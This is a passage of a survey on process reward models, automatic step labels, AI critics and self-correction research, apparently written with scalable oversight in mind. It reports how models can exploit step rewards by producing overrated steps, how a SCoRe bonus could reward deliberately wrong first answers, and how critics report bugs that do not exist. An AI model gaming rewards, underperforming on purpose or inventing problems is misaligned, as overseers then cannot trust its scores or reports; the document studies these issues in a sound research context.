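| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
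| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives 224 questions, but the exams in its table add up to 234, and the overall percentages fit 234. The outcome reward model did worse than majority voting, which needs no training, on all three AP exams. It beat voting overall only because of the contest problems, where the right answer is often in the minority. The process reward model scored highest on every exam, including chemistry and physics, which its step labels did not cover.

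The outcome reward model had trained on different solutions from the process reward model, though. Its training set contained 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, so it was more than ten times as large and lacked the bias towards wrong answers. It also suffered from false positives like the face-mask solution. To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues went back to their small models and trained three reward models on identical solutions. One learned from the large process reward model's label for each step, one from its label for the whole solution, and one from the answer key.

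Reward models trained on step verdicts performed best at every dataset size. Those trained on the large model's whole-solution verdicts did better than those trained on the answer key, so false positives explain part of the gap between process and outcome labels. Lightman attributed the rest to more detailed feedback, and thought an outcome reward model might close the gap "with a lot more data".

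That fits the team's explanation of why DeepMind had found no difference. In the small-model experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only when it had more labels. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, which on this explanation was too few to show a difference. The explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different models and benchmarks.

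### The negative alignment tax

Safety researchers use "alignment tax" for the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method, a loss that Leike and colleagues had wanted to avoid. OpenAI argued in its announcement of the study, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". It produced better answers and was also supposed to be safer, because it rewards a model for reasoning that people have approved and makes that reasoning easier to interpret.

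The first part of the argument has good evidence, but the second has almost none, because the study didn't train a generator on step rewards. Lightman and colleagues taught the generator to put each step on its own line, then kept it fixed and left training it by reinforcement learning for later work. They trained a reward model to choose among the generator's answers. The announcement described the work as training a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and said the method directly teaches a model to produce a chain of thought that humans endorse. A reader could easily have taken this to mean that GPT-4 had learned to reason differently. Among these experiments, only DeepMind's used step rewards to train a generator, and its process reward model did about as well as its outcome reward model on both final answers and reasoning.

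The experiments also measured only capability, and every reported score is the share of problems with the right final answer. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, the OpenAI team did not report how often the chosen solutions contained faulty reasoning. They also did not test whether people found those solutions easier to follow, or whether the model behaved better on anything besides exam questions. In a mathematics problem, an "aligned" chain of thought is a correct one, so these tests cannot measure alignment separately from mathematical skill. Uesato and colleagues had cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces its answer, in which case approving the text would not mean approving the process.

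Whether the tax stays negative is a separate dispute. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts a very big tax by the time AI is capable enough for alignment to matter most. DeepMind's chip example shows how such a tax could arise. A system rewarded only for steps its supervisors understand and approve will struggle to find a good design that they would not have recognised. *The case for a negative alignment tax* welcomes techniques that make models both safer and more capable, but warns about safetywashing, which means presenting capability gains as safety progress.

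"Let's Verify Step by Step" came from OpenAI researchers with mixed motives. They included Jan Leike, lead author of the 2018 plan for reward modelling, and Karl Cobbe, whose 2021 verifier was built to raise scores. In his talk, Lightman described the central problem of his group, MathGen, as getting language models to reason better about mathematics, and he raised the alignment tax as his final point. The group seems to have cared more about the mathematics than about any particular method. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Lightman recalled when a model on the way to o1 scored higher on mathematics tests than any of the "bespoke systems" his colleagues had built.

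## Process reward models without human labels, and what they do in search and training

People had to read 75,000 solutions to make PRM800K, and few other groups could pay for that. Within months, researchers at Chinese universities and companies, and later at Google, found ways to generate step labels automatically. They worked mostly outside safety research and wanted models to score higher in mathematics. Their labels cost far less than OpenAI's but measure something different.

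### Scoring a step by where it leads

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at DeepSeek, counted a step as good if the right answer could still be reached from it. To label a step, their program took the solution up to that point, had a language model finish it eight times, and compared each final answer with the key. If six of the eight were right, the step scored 0.75. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, one based on random sampling. The idea came from game-playing programs, which can judge a board position by playing the game out many times.

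The reward model learned from a cruder label, which was easier to fit into ordinary language-model training. A step counted as good if any of its eight continuations reached the right answer, so scores of 0.75 and 0.125 became the same label. The researchers checked such labels against 160 steps they had marked by hand. With four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, the labels were right 86% of the time. More continuations made them less accurate, because extra tries raise the chance of reaching the right answer from a bad step. The automatic labels that Li and colleagues used in 2022 were right at most 76% of the time on the same check.

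### A chance of success is not a judgement of correctness

Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the model finishing the solution succeeds one time in 100. There is a 92% chance (0.99^8) that all eight continuations fail and the program marks the correct step as wrong. Easy problems produce the opposite error. If the model notices and repairs a mistake one time in five, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds and the program marks the mistaken step as correct. The label also depends on which model finishes the solution, since a stronger one would recover from more bad steps.

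Reinforcement learning researchers call an estimate of future success a value, and a model that produces one a value model. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, showed that final-answer labels alone are enough to train one. They gave every step of a solution the label of its final answer, much as Cobbe and colleagues had done with every token. A model trained to minimize squared error on these labels does best by predicting the average label among all solutions that begin the same way. If three in four solutions with the same first two steps end correctly, the best prediction after the second step is 0.75. Math-Shepherd estimates the same quantity, but it has to generate extra continuations from each step to do so.

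Yu and colleagues preferred values for guiding a model through an unfinished solution, because a step can be correct without leading to the answer. A supervisor who wants to know whether the reasoning is sound needs judgements of whether each step is correct, like those PRM800K's annotators gave.

### Finding the first error by binary search

Running eight continuations for every step of every solution takes a lot of computation. Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google reduced it with a method called OmegaPRM, described in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). The method relies on a point from Lightman and colleagues that labels up to the first error are enough to train a process reward model.

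In a 16-step solution with a wrong answer, the first error might be in step 11. The program first writes eight continuations from step 8, the halfway point. Some reach the right answer, so it treats the error as coming later. None succeed from step 12, some succeed from step 10, and none succeed from step 11, so step 11 must contain the error. The search takes four tests and 32 continuations, while testing after every step would take 128. The program also stores the continuations and searches the failed ones for errors in the same way. With the same computation, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels this way, 75 times the 200,000 they collected by testing every step.

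The method still needs an answer key. It also shares the weakness of the labels, because if the model recovers from an early mistake, the search will move to the wrong half of the solution.

### Ranking whole solutions

The simplest use is best-of-n. With 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Math-Shepherd picked a correct answer for 44.5% of the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had held out, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. The gain over voting was smaller with DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, at 47.0% against 45.4%. When a small reward model ranked a large generator's solutions, the results were worse than majority voting, which is discouraging for the idea that weak checkers can oversee strong models.

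Luo and colleagues reported that OmegaPRM helped raise a version of Google's Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on the same problems. Most of the gain came from sampling 64 solutions and voting, which reached 67.2% without a reward model. Weighting the votes with a model trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%, and training that model on OmegaPRM's labels instead gave 69.4%.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team then compared the sources of labels directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on different labels and had each model choose among eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. They also tested the models on *ProcessBench* (2024), which contains 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the earliest wrong step. A model must find that step or mark the solution correct. The score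 is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that marks every solution correct scores zero.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Qwen's own Monte Carlo labels | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model asked to judge each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
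| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Majority voting scored 66.2%, better than all four. Training on human labels gave the best results for locating errors, even though that set was the smallest and covered only MATH problems. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the model trained on human labels scored 44.3 and the one trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels scored 19.8. On GSM8K the Monte Carlo model did better, 74.0 to 68.2. This pattern fits the arithmetic above, because sampling is a poor test of a step when most continuations fail anyway.

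The best error-finder was not the best at picking answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that generators often reach right answers through wrong steps, so a strict checker loses points on the benchmark by marking down solutions that a lenient one keeps. In ProcessBench, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with a correct final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Existing process reward models tended to give their lowest score to the final step, a sign that they were mostly judging the answer.

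Zhang and colleagues improved their labels by keeping only solutions where the Monte Carlo method and the judging model placed the error in the same step. This removed about 60% of the data, but training on the rest worked as well as training on the full set with the judge's labels.

### Guiding a search

A process reward model can also guide a generator while it writes a solution. In beam search, the generator proposes several next steps, the reward model scores them, and the search keeps only the best few partial solutions. Monte Carlo tree search tries many branches, scores their outcomes, and explores the promising ones further.

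In early work, Yu and colleagues tested their value model on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Their 7-billion-parameter generator solved 11% of the puzzles by itself, 11.7% with a majority vote over 100 attempts, and 78.7% with beam search guided by the value model. Steering early helps because a bad first move usually makes the puzzle unsolvable.

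The gain did not carry over to stronger models on ordinary mathematics. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the methods on 23 benchmark sets, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator and the reward model from Zhang and colleagues' work. Using the reward model to choose the best of eight complete solutions averaged 72.7%, compared with 71.9% for the best form of beam search and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search. Neither search method differed significantly from best-of-eight, and both generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the reward model sometimes ranked a wrong solution above a correct one.

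The reward model's scores were less reliable earlier in a solution, where a search needs them most. Their correlation with the final result was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The top-scoring best-of-eight method used only the last step's score, though averaging all the step scores did about as well.

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, presented at a 2026 conference, Chen, Wang and colleagues found instead that tree search did best when computation was plentiful and that best-of-n was the practical choice otherwise. The disagreement may come from the test problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured mathematics on MATH-500 and PRM800K, which are close to the data behind their reward models, and Cinquin and colleagues found that a reward model's scores track correctness much better on benchmarks it was trained on.

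Results from newer systems are mixed. *PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) added a shared memory of good and bad steps to the search. With GPT-4.1-mini it scored 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, compared with 48.7% for the plain model and 50.0% for a rival search that can also look up documents. The contest has 30 questions, so the lead over the rival is one question. With a Qwen model the rival scored higher. An older tree search guided by a process reward model scored 20% with either generator, far below the plain model.

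### Serving as the training reward

The Math-Shepherd team also trained generators on its step scores, an approach DeepMind had tried with human labels in 2022. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with a reward after each step, and to 31.3% with a single score from an outcome reward model. On GSM8K, it rose from 77.9% to 84.1% with step rewards and to 81.8% with the outcome score. Before training, using Math-Shepherd to rank 256 solutions was more accurate than majority voting on the 500 MATH problems, 37.3% to 35.1%. After training, majority voting was more accurate, 42.3% to 41.1%, and the researchers concluded that the reward model was too weak to supervise the improved generator.

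DeepSeek continued this work with DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model released in February 2024. It used the Math-Shepherd method to build the reward model's training data, and reinforcement learning raised DeepSeekMath's MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%. A year later, DeepSeek trained R1 without process rewards, for reasons it explained in the R1 paper.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes how to get step rewards without step labels, an approach used in PRIME, a training method from early 2025. Developers train a copy of a language model on final-answer labels and compare it with the original. A step's reward is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the trained copy divided by its probability under the original, so the reward is positive when training made the step more likely and negative when it made it less likely. The step rewards add up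 to a score for the whole solution, and only that total has to match the label. Adding step-level data brought no further gain. PRIME updates this reward model as the generator learns and adds the final-answer check to the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. PRIME's developers reported an average improvement of 15.1% across several benchmarks, but the final-answer check contributed to that too.

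Two reward models of this kind from the same project score only about 31 on ProcessBench, so they are poor at locating errors. Any benefit they bring to training does not come from recognising bad steps the way a person would.

Step rewards are also easy to exploit. If training adds up the scores of all later steps, a model can get more reward by producing steps that the reward model overrates. The PURE method limits this by giving the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and zero to later steps. Scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 become 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the model gains nothing by surrounding a bad step with good-looking ones.

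Microsoft's rStar-Math (January 2025), summarised in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), uses a small generator to search for solutions whose steps include Python code, and discards steps whose code fails. It trains a better generator and a better process reward model on the remaining solutions, then searches again with both. After four rounds on 747,000 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME. The search, the code checks and the repeated training all contributed, so it is hard to tell from these scores how much the reward model helped on its own.

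### Process reward models in 2026

Chen and colleagues trained these reward models at seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that accuracy rose quickly with size at first and then more slowly. They also found that reward models trained on mathematics ranked computer programs about as well as those trained on code.

Letting a checker reason before it judges can help more than making it larger. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained a model to reason about each step in writing and run a short program to test it before giving a verdict. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, and 80.5 when eight verdicts were averaged. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter reward model, which gives a number without reasoning, scored 78.3. Most of the gain came from the written reasoning, since a version trained on the same data to answer only yes or no scored 60.0.

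Zhao and colleagues also changed the labels, marking a step as bad if the chance of success after it is less than 80% of the chance before it. A step that lowers the chance from 0.75 to 0.5 gets marked as bad, though Math-Shepherd would have accepted it. They still discarded about half of their candidates because a judging model disagreed with the labels.

GenPRM started from models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output, and QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, wrote the explanations used to train GenPRM. Without any training as step checkers, QwQ-32B scores 83.7 on ProcessBench and OpenAI's o1-mini scores 87.9. By 2025, then, reasoning models were improving process reward models at least as much as process reward models were improving them.

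For agents, models that act through tools or websites, a single action is often neither right nor wrong. Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, notes that an action's worth must be estimated from the outcome. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) does this by comparing two complete attempts at the same task and fitting step rewards whose sum is higher for the better attempt. These step rewards are again values, and a careless action that happens to work can earn a good score.

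Formal tools avoid that problem where they apply. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, had models write solutions in formal logic and checked every step with Z3, an automatic solver, or Isabelle, a proof assistant. Given "A implies B", "B implies C" and A, the solver accepts the step to B. It rejects a second step that derives C from B and the first rule, because deriving C requires the second rule. Labelling needs no person and no sampling, and each label records whether the step is correct. Training on 40,000 such steps also helped with mistakes in ordinary prose. On ProcessBench, a Qwen model's chance of scoring a random correct step above a random wrong one rose from 75.9% to 85.8%. Average best-of-seven accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose only slightly, from 64.8% to 66.2%.

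### How much of this rests on PRM800K

Work on process reward models without human labels still relies on OpenAI's human-labeled work for much of its evidence and several of its methods. *Math-Shepherd* and the OmegaPRM paper by Luo and colleagues both cite OpenAI's result as a reason to want step labels, and both test on OpenAI's 500 held-out problems. OmegaPRM also prioritizes wrong solutions that looked likely to succeed, an idea the paper credits to OpenAI's "convincing wrong-answer" selection. OpenAI's PRM800K data also remained in use. In November 2026, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* built its training set from PRM800K, with GPT-4.1 marking the first wrong step. *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses the proof checker Lean to label steps in written proofs, trained a PRM800K verifier for comparison.

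The main automatic recipe for labeling steps did not need PRM800K's human labels. Its Monte Carlo method came from game-playing programs, Li and colleagues had made automatic step labels a year before PRM800K, and DeepMind had already trained a generator on step rewards. Reward models trained on Math-Shepherd's labels ranked solutions from open models better than those trained on PRM800K's. Math-Shepherd attributes this to having four times as much data, drawn from models like those being ranked. Without PRM800K, this work would probably have started a little later and with a weaker case.

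Human labels were hardest to replace for finding the wrong step, which is what oversight needs. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that step annotations still mattered most for this task and that automatic substitutes did very poorly at it. Choosing answers and training generators depend much less on this skill, and groups working on those uses could mostly do without the labels.

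## Critics and self-correction

A process reward model can mark the step where a solution goes wrong, but it returns only a number. A critic returns written comments, which a person can check against the answer. A developer can also give the comments back to the generator and ask for a better draft.

Training a critic is harder than training a reward model on final answers, because a critique can't be checked against a known correct answer. Someone has to judge, for example, whether a critique that describes a serious bug but adds a false claim is better than one that makes two small, true complaints and misses the bug.

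### Critiques that help people judge summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate paid labelers, who summarized some aspect of a story or article, pointed out flaws in other summaries, rewrote summaries to fix the flaws, and judged whether critiques were valid and helpful. One model learned all of these tasks. In one example, the text is about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve, the hero of the video game Minecraft. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, the critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary adds this.

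In the main experiment, labelers looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques on the screen. Assisted labelers found 50% more flaws, but this gain could be inflated, because people who see a list of complaints may accept bad ones. As a check, the researchers used summaries that labelers had written to mislead. The writers knew which flaws they had hidden, and they read the other labelers' critiques to see who had found them. Assisted labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time and unassisted labelers 27%. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. The task was not very hard, since a person could check a summary in about ten minutes, and the researchers warned that the result might not carry over to work that people struggle to judge.

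Another of their results is less encouraging for oversight. The researchers compared two ways of choosing between a pair of the model's own summaries. One used a score from the model's yes-or-no answer to whether a summary had flaws, and the other used how severe people rated its written critiques. The score picked better summaries, and the gap did not shrink as models grew, though critiques did better on two of four artificial tasks. The researchers concluded that large models still had relevant knowledge that they did not put into critiques. The score is enough for a developer who only wants the best answer, but an overseer needs the explanation.

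### CriticGPT and the bugs that contractors planted

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to computer code and reinforcement learning in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on supervising AI systems more capable than people. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model.

People can't reliably rate critiques of a program if they don't know whether it has a bug. The team therefore had contractors plant the bugs:

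1. A contractor edits a program that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug, and describes it as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three tries.
2. The same contractor ranks three critiques from models alongside that description.
3. The team trains a reward model to predict the rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

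When the team used only programs without planted bugs, the raters agreed with each other less and the critics performed much worse.

For comparison, other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the programs by hand, taking about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on programs with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. The natural bugs were usually easier for people to spot, since a contractor had already caught each one in ordinary rating work. The team roughly extrapolated that ChatGPT without the critic training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match CriticGPT on planted bugs.

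The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, much more often than people did. A long list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. To control this, the team added a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a passage that it quotes from the program. The search makes it open a new quotation, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats this for four rounds, which produces 28 critiques. It returns the one with the highest total of

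reward score + m × number of quoted passages,

where m is a number that the developer chooses. Suppose that one critique scores 2.0 with two comments and another scores 1.5 with five. If m is 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 2.0, and the short critique wins. If m is 0.3, they are 2.6 and 3.0, and the long one wins. A developer can therefore trade invented bugs against missed ones without retraining the critic. The team did not know which setting would produce the best ratings for training ChatGPT.

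Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they thought were wrong produced critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the model's but more than those of unaided contractors.

The critic also read answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. In a check without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a rating that low only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, so it doesn't mean that critics make people four times as good at finding mistakes.

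The team did not test whether this oversight tool would improve a model trained with its help, because training a second ChatGPT on critic-assisted ratings cost too much. It assumed that better bug-catching would lead to better ratings, and better ratings to a better model. It also noted that a critic might introduce consistent biases of its own and make the trained model worse.

### Draft, critique, revise

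A generator can also use critiques directly to revise its own output. When Saunders and colleagues had their larger models revise summaries this way, critiques seemed to help only if the model wrote several and used the one it scored as most helpful. Even then, the result was about as good as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best, which took roughly the same computation.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, showed that the loop could work without training. A single model writes a draft, then gives feedback on it and revises it up to four times. The prompts contain a few examples of feedback that names a specific fault and a way to fix it. Asked to add up the numbers from 1 to N, a model wrote a loop, criticized it as slow, and replaced it with the formula N(N + 1)/2.

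The gains were large where quality is a matter of degree. A GPT-4 judge preferred GPT-4's revised replies in 74.6% of dialogues, and the share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. In mathematics the loop barely helped. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% on school word problems, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. The weak point was the feedback, since ChatGPT found nothing wrong with its own solutions 94% of the time. When an outside source flagged wrong answers, the gain exceeded five points. In a sample of 35 failed revisions of programs and mathematical solutions, the critique put the error in the wrong place 33% of the time and suggested the wrong fix 61% of the time. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6% of cases.

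*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) kept the critiques in a memory that carries over between attempts. An agent tries a task, and an evaluator judges whether it succeeded. If it failed, the model writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. For example, an agent in a simulated house failed at the task of examining a mug under a desk lamp, noted which desk the lamp was on, and succeeded on its next try.

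For programming, the evaluator was a set of tests that the model wrote. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the method raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. Shinn and colleagues then removed parts of the method on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. With tests but no written reflection, the score stayed at 60%. With reflection but no tests, it fell to 52%, because the model had no way to identify programs that were already correct and introduced errors into some of them.

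The method also depended on good tests, because a critic that relies on a verifier's verdict will miss the errors the verifier misses. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the method lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests there, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

### Right answers as a stopping rule

Several early reports of successful self-correction depended on information that a model would not have in practice. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some tests had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The program kept any answer that matched the key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. A right answer could never turn into a wrong one, so accuracy could not fall. Reflexion's question-answering test had used the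 key in this way.

Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with the answer key and then without it, leaving the model to decide whether to change its answer:

| Model | Test | First answer | Revision, stopping when right | Revision without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
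| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Without the key, every score fell. On CommonSenseQA, the stopping rule could raise the score without any reasoning. Each question has five options, so if a program replaced GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random guesses among the untried options, two guesses per question would correct half of them on average. That would raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

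The basic problem was that the models could not judge their own reasoning. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often turned a correct answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that self-correction could still work for style or safety, because models can often tell when a reply is inappropriate.

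Huang and colleagues found unfair comparisons in earlier studies of self-correction. When three copies of ChatGPT criticized one another's solutions over two rounds, they scored 83.0% on the GSM8K math benchmark, but a majority vote over the same number of answers scored 88.2%. In a Self-Refine test, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, but the initial prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. Once Huang and colleagues added that request, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered the figure to 75.1%.

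### Training a model to revise its own answers

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train the missing skill of self-correction. Their Google DeepMind method, SCoRe, uses the answer key only during training. At test time, the model sees its first solution, is told that the solution might contain an error, and must decide whether to change anything.

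When the starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, revised its answers to 500 MATH problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because it corrected 4.6% of the answers but changed 15.8% from right to wrong. The team first tried fine-tuning it on wrong solutions followed by right ones. The fine-tuned models spoiled fewer right answers but mostly learned to leave their first attempt alone. They were also worse at correcting their own new mistakes than the old ones in the training data.

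Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same problem. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded a model for a correct second answer, its first and second answers both improved, but the difference between them did not grow. A model can get full reward on the training problems either by learning to find and fix its mistakes or by learning to give its best answer first and then repeat it, and this model learned to repeat.

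SCoRe makes repeating less attractive in two stages. In the first, the model earns reward for its second answer only, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't improve the first answer, so it has to learn to make useful changes. In the second stage the model earns reward for both answers plus a bonus, which is a constant times the second answer's reward minus the first's. With a constant of 2, the totals are:

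| First answer | Second answer | Reward for answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

With this bonus, a model could increase its reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. That did not show up in the results, where first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

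After SCoRe training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second. In revising, the model corrected 5.8% of the answers and made 1.4% wrong. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between this 4.4-point rise and the original model's 11.2-point fall, so most of it comes from no longer making answers worse. A fairer baseline is the paper's model trained by reinforcement learning to answer only once, which reached 61.8%, so learning to revise added 2.6 points. On HumanEval, revising raised accuracy more, from 52.4% to 64.6%.

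Revision also used computation more efficiently than Saunders and colleagues had found. Majority voting over 32 solutions per problem gained 7.4 points over a single answer, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once, and then voting gained 10.5 points.

However, *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the first-stage penalty made training collapse in small models, with the reward falling to zero. A small model that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning did not collapse, which fits the paper's explanation that small models start with too little ability to correct themselves. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to recheck its work when rewarded for correct final answers, with no separate revision stage.

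### Critiques as training material

Training on critiques can also improve a model that doesn't write them when used. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, trained verifiers on 30,000 written critiques before the usual training on right-or-wrong labels, and called the result Math-Minos. GPT-4 wrote the critiques, but it judged only 59.7% of steps correctly on MATH, a set of harder problems, so the team told it whether each step was correct and asked only for an explanation.

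The finished verifier returns only a score, so it runs as fast as any other verifier. Adding critiques brought small gains from a small amount of data. When choosing among 256 solutions, the version that scores whole solutions reached 87.3% on GSM8K and 37.4% on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 86.2% and 35.9% for the same verifier without critiques. As a training reward, it raised a 7-billion-parameter generator to 83.6% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary verifier.

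Generators can learn from critiques too. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, collected 50,000 questions, mostly on mathematics and science, with unreliable answers from the web, and had GPT-4o criticize each answer. They trained models to write those critiques, then tested the models on solving problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 37.8% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 50.4% after imitating GPT-4o's own solutions, and 57.1% after learning to write the critiques.

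The method matched SimpleRL, an open replication of DeepSeek-R1's training, on average score (50.2% and 50.9%) with 8 hours of GPU time instead of 1,152. The 8 hours exclude the computation GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques. The comparison is also between a model that learned from a much stronger teacher and one that learned mostly from checked answers. When the weaker GPT-4o mini wrote the critiques, the six-benchmark average fell to 52.0%.

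In 2026 researchers were using reinforcement learning to train critics on whether their advice worked. The critic in *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine pictures and text, earns reward for scoring right drafts high and wrong drafts low. It earns more if its feedback leads a second, fixed model to a better revision. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a critique earns reward only if it names a real weakness, the generator follows it, and the weak aspect improves. The critic and the generator train in turns, so the advice continues to match what the generator can carry out. Other developers have verifiers write critiques as part of the training reward for tasks without checkable answers.

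CriticGPT's reward came from people comparing critiques, whereas these newer rewards come from a critique's effect on a generator. A critique can lead to a better answer even if it is partly wrong, as happened with a third of the critiques in Self-Refine's successful revisions. Training only on improvement would reinforce those critiques, although they would mislead a person who relied on them. The requirement to name a real weakness partly guards against this, if something can judge which weaknesses are real.

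### Whether self-correction came from oversight research

McAleese and colleagues divided past work on critiques into two lines. Self-correction uses extra computation to improve a model's answer, while scalable oversight aims to help a person judge the answer without trying to make the model more capable. The division does not fit their closest predecessor neatly, because Saunders and colleagues tested both uses in one paper.

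Oversight researchers at OpenAI had models revising summaries from critiques in June 2022, nine months before Self-Refine and Reflexion appeared. In December 2022 the AI company Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers to make them less harmful. Self-Refine cites both papers and lists the OpenAI one among earlier methods that train a model to revise. Its stated inspiration, however, is how people edit their own writing, and it also cites work from 2020 that used compiler error messages to guide program repair. Reflexion cites neither safety paper. Huang and colleagues cite Constitutional AI but not the OpenAI paper, and Kumar and colleagues cite the OpenAI paper once, for revisions that people wrote.

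The citations suggest that self-correction developed mostly separately from oversight research, with some knowledge of it. The timing also suggests this. Prompting a model to criticize and revise its draft requires little besides a capable model, and by March 2023 anyone could buy access to one. Two groups published versions of the method that month. It would probably have appeared at about the same time without the 2022 papers.

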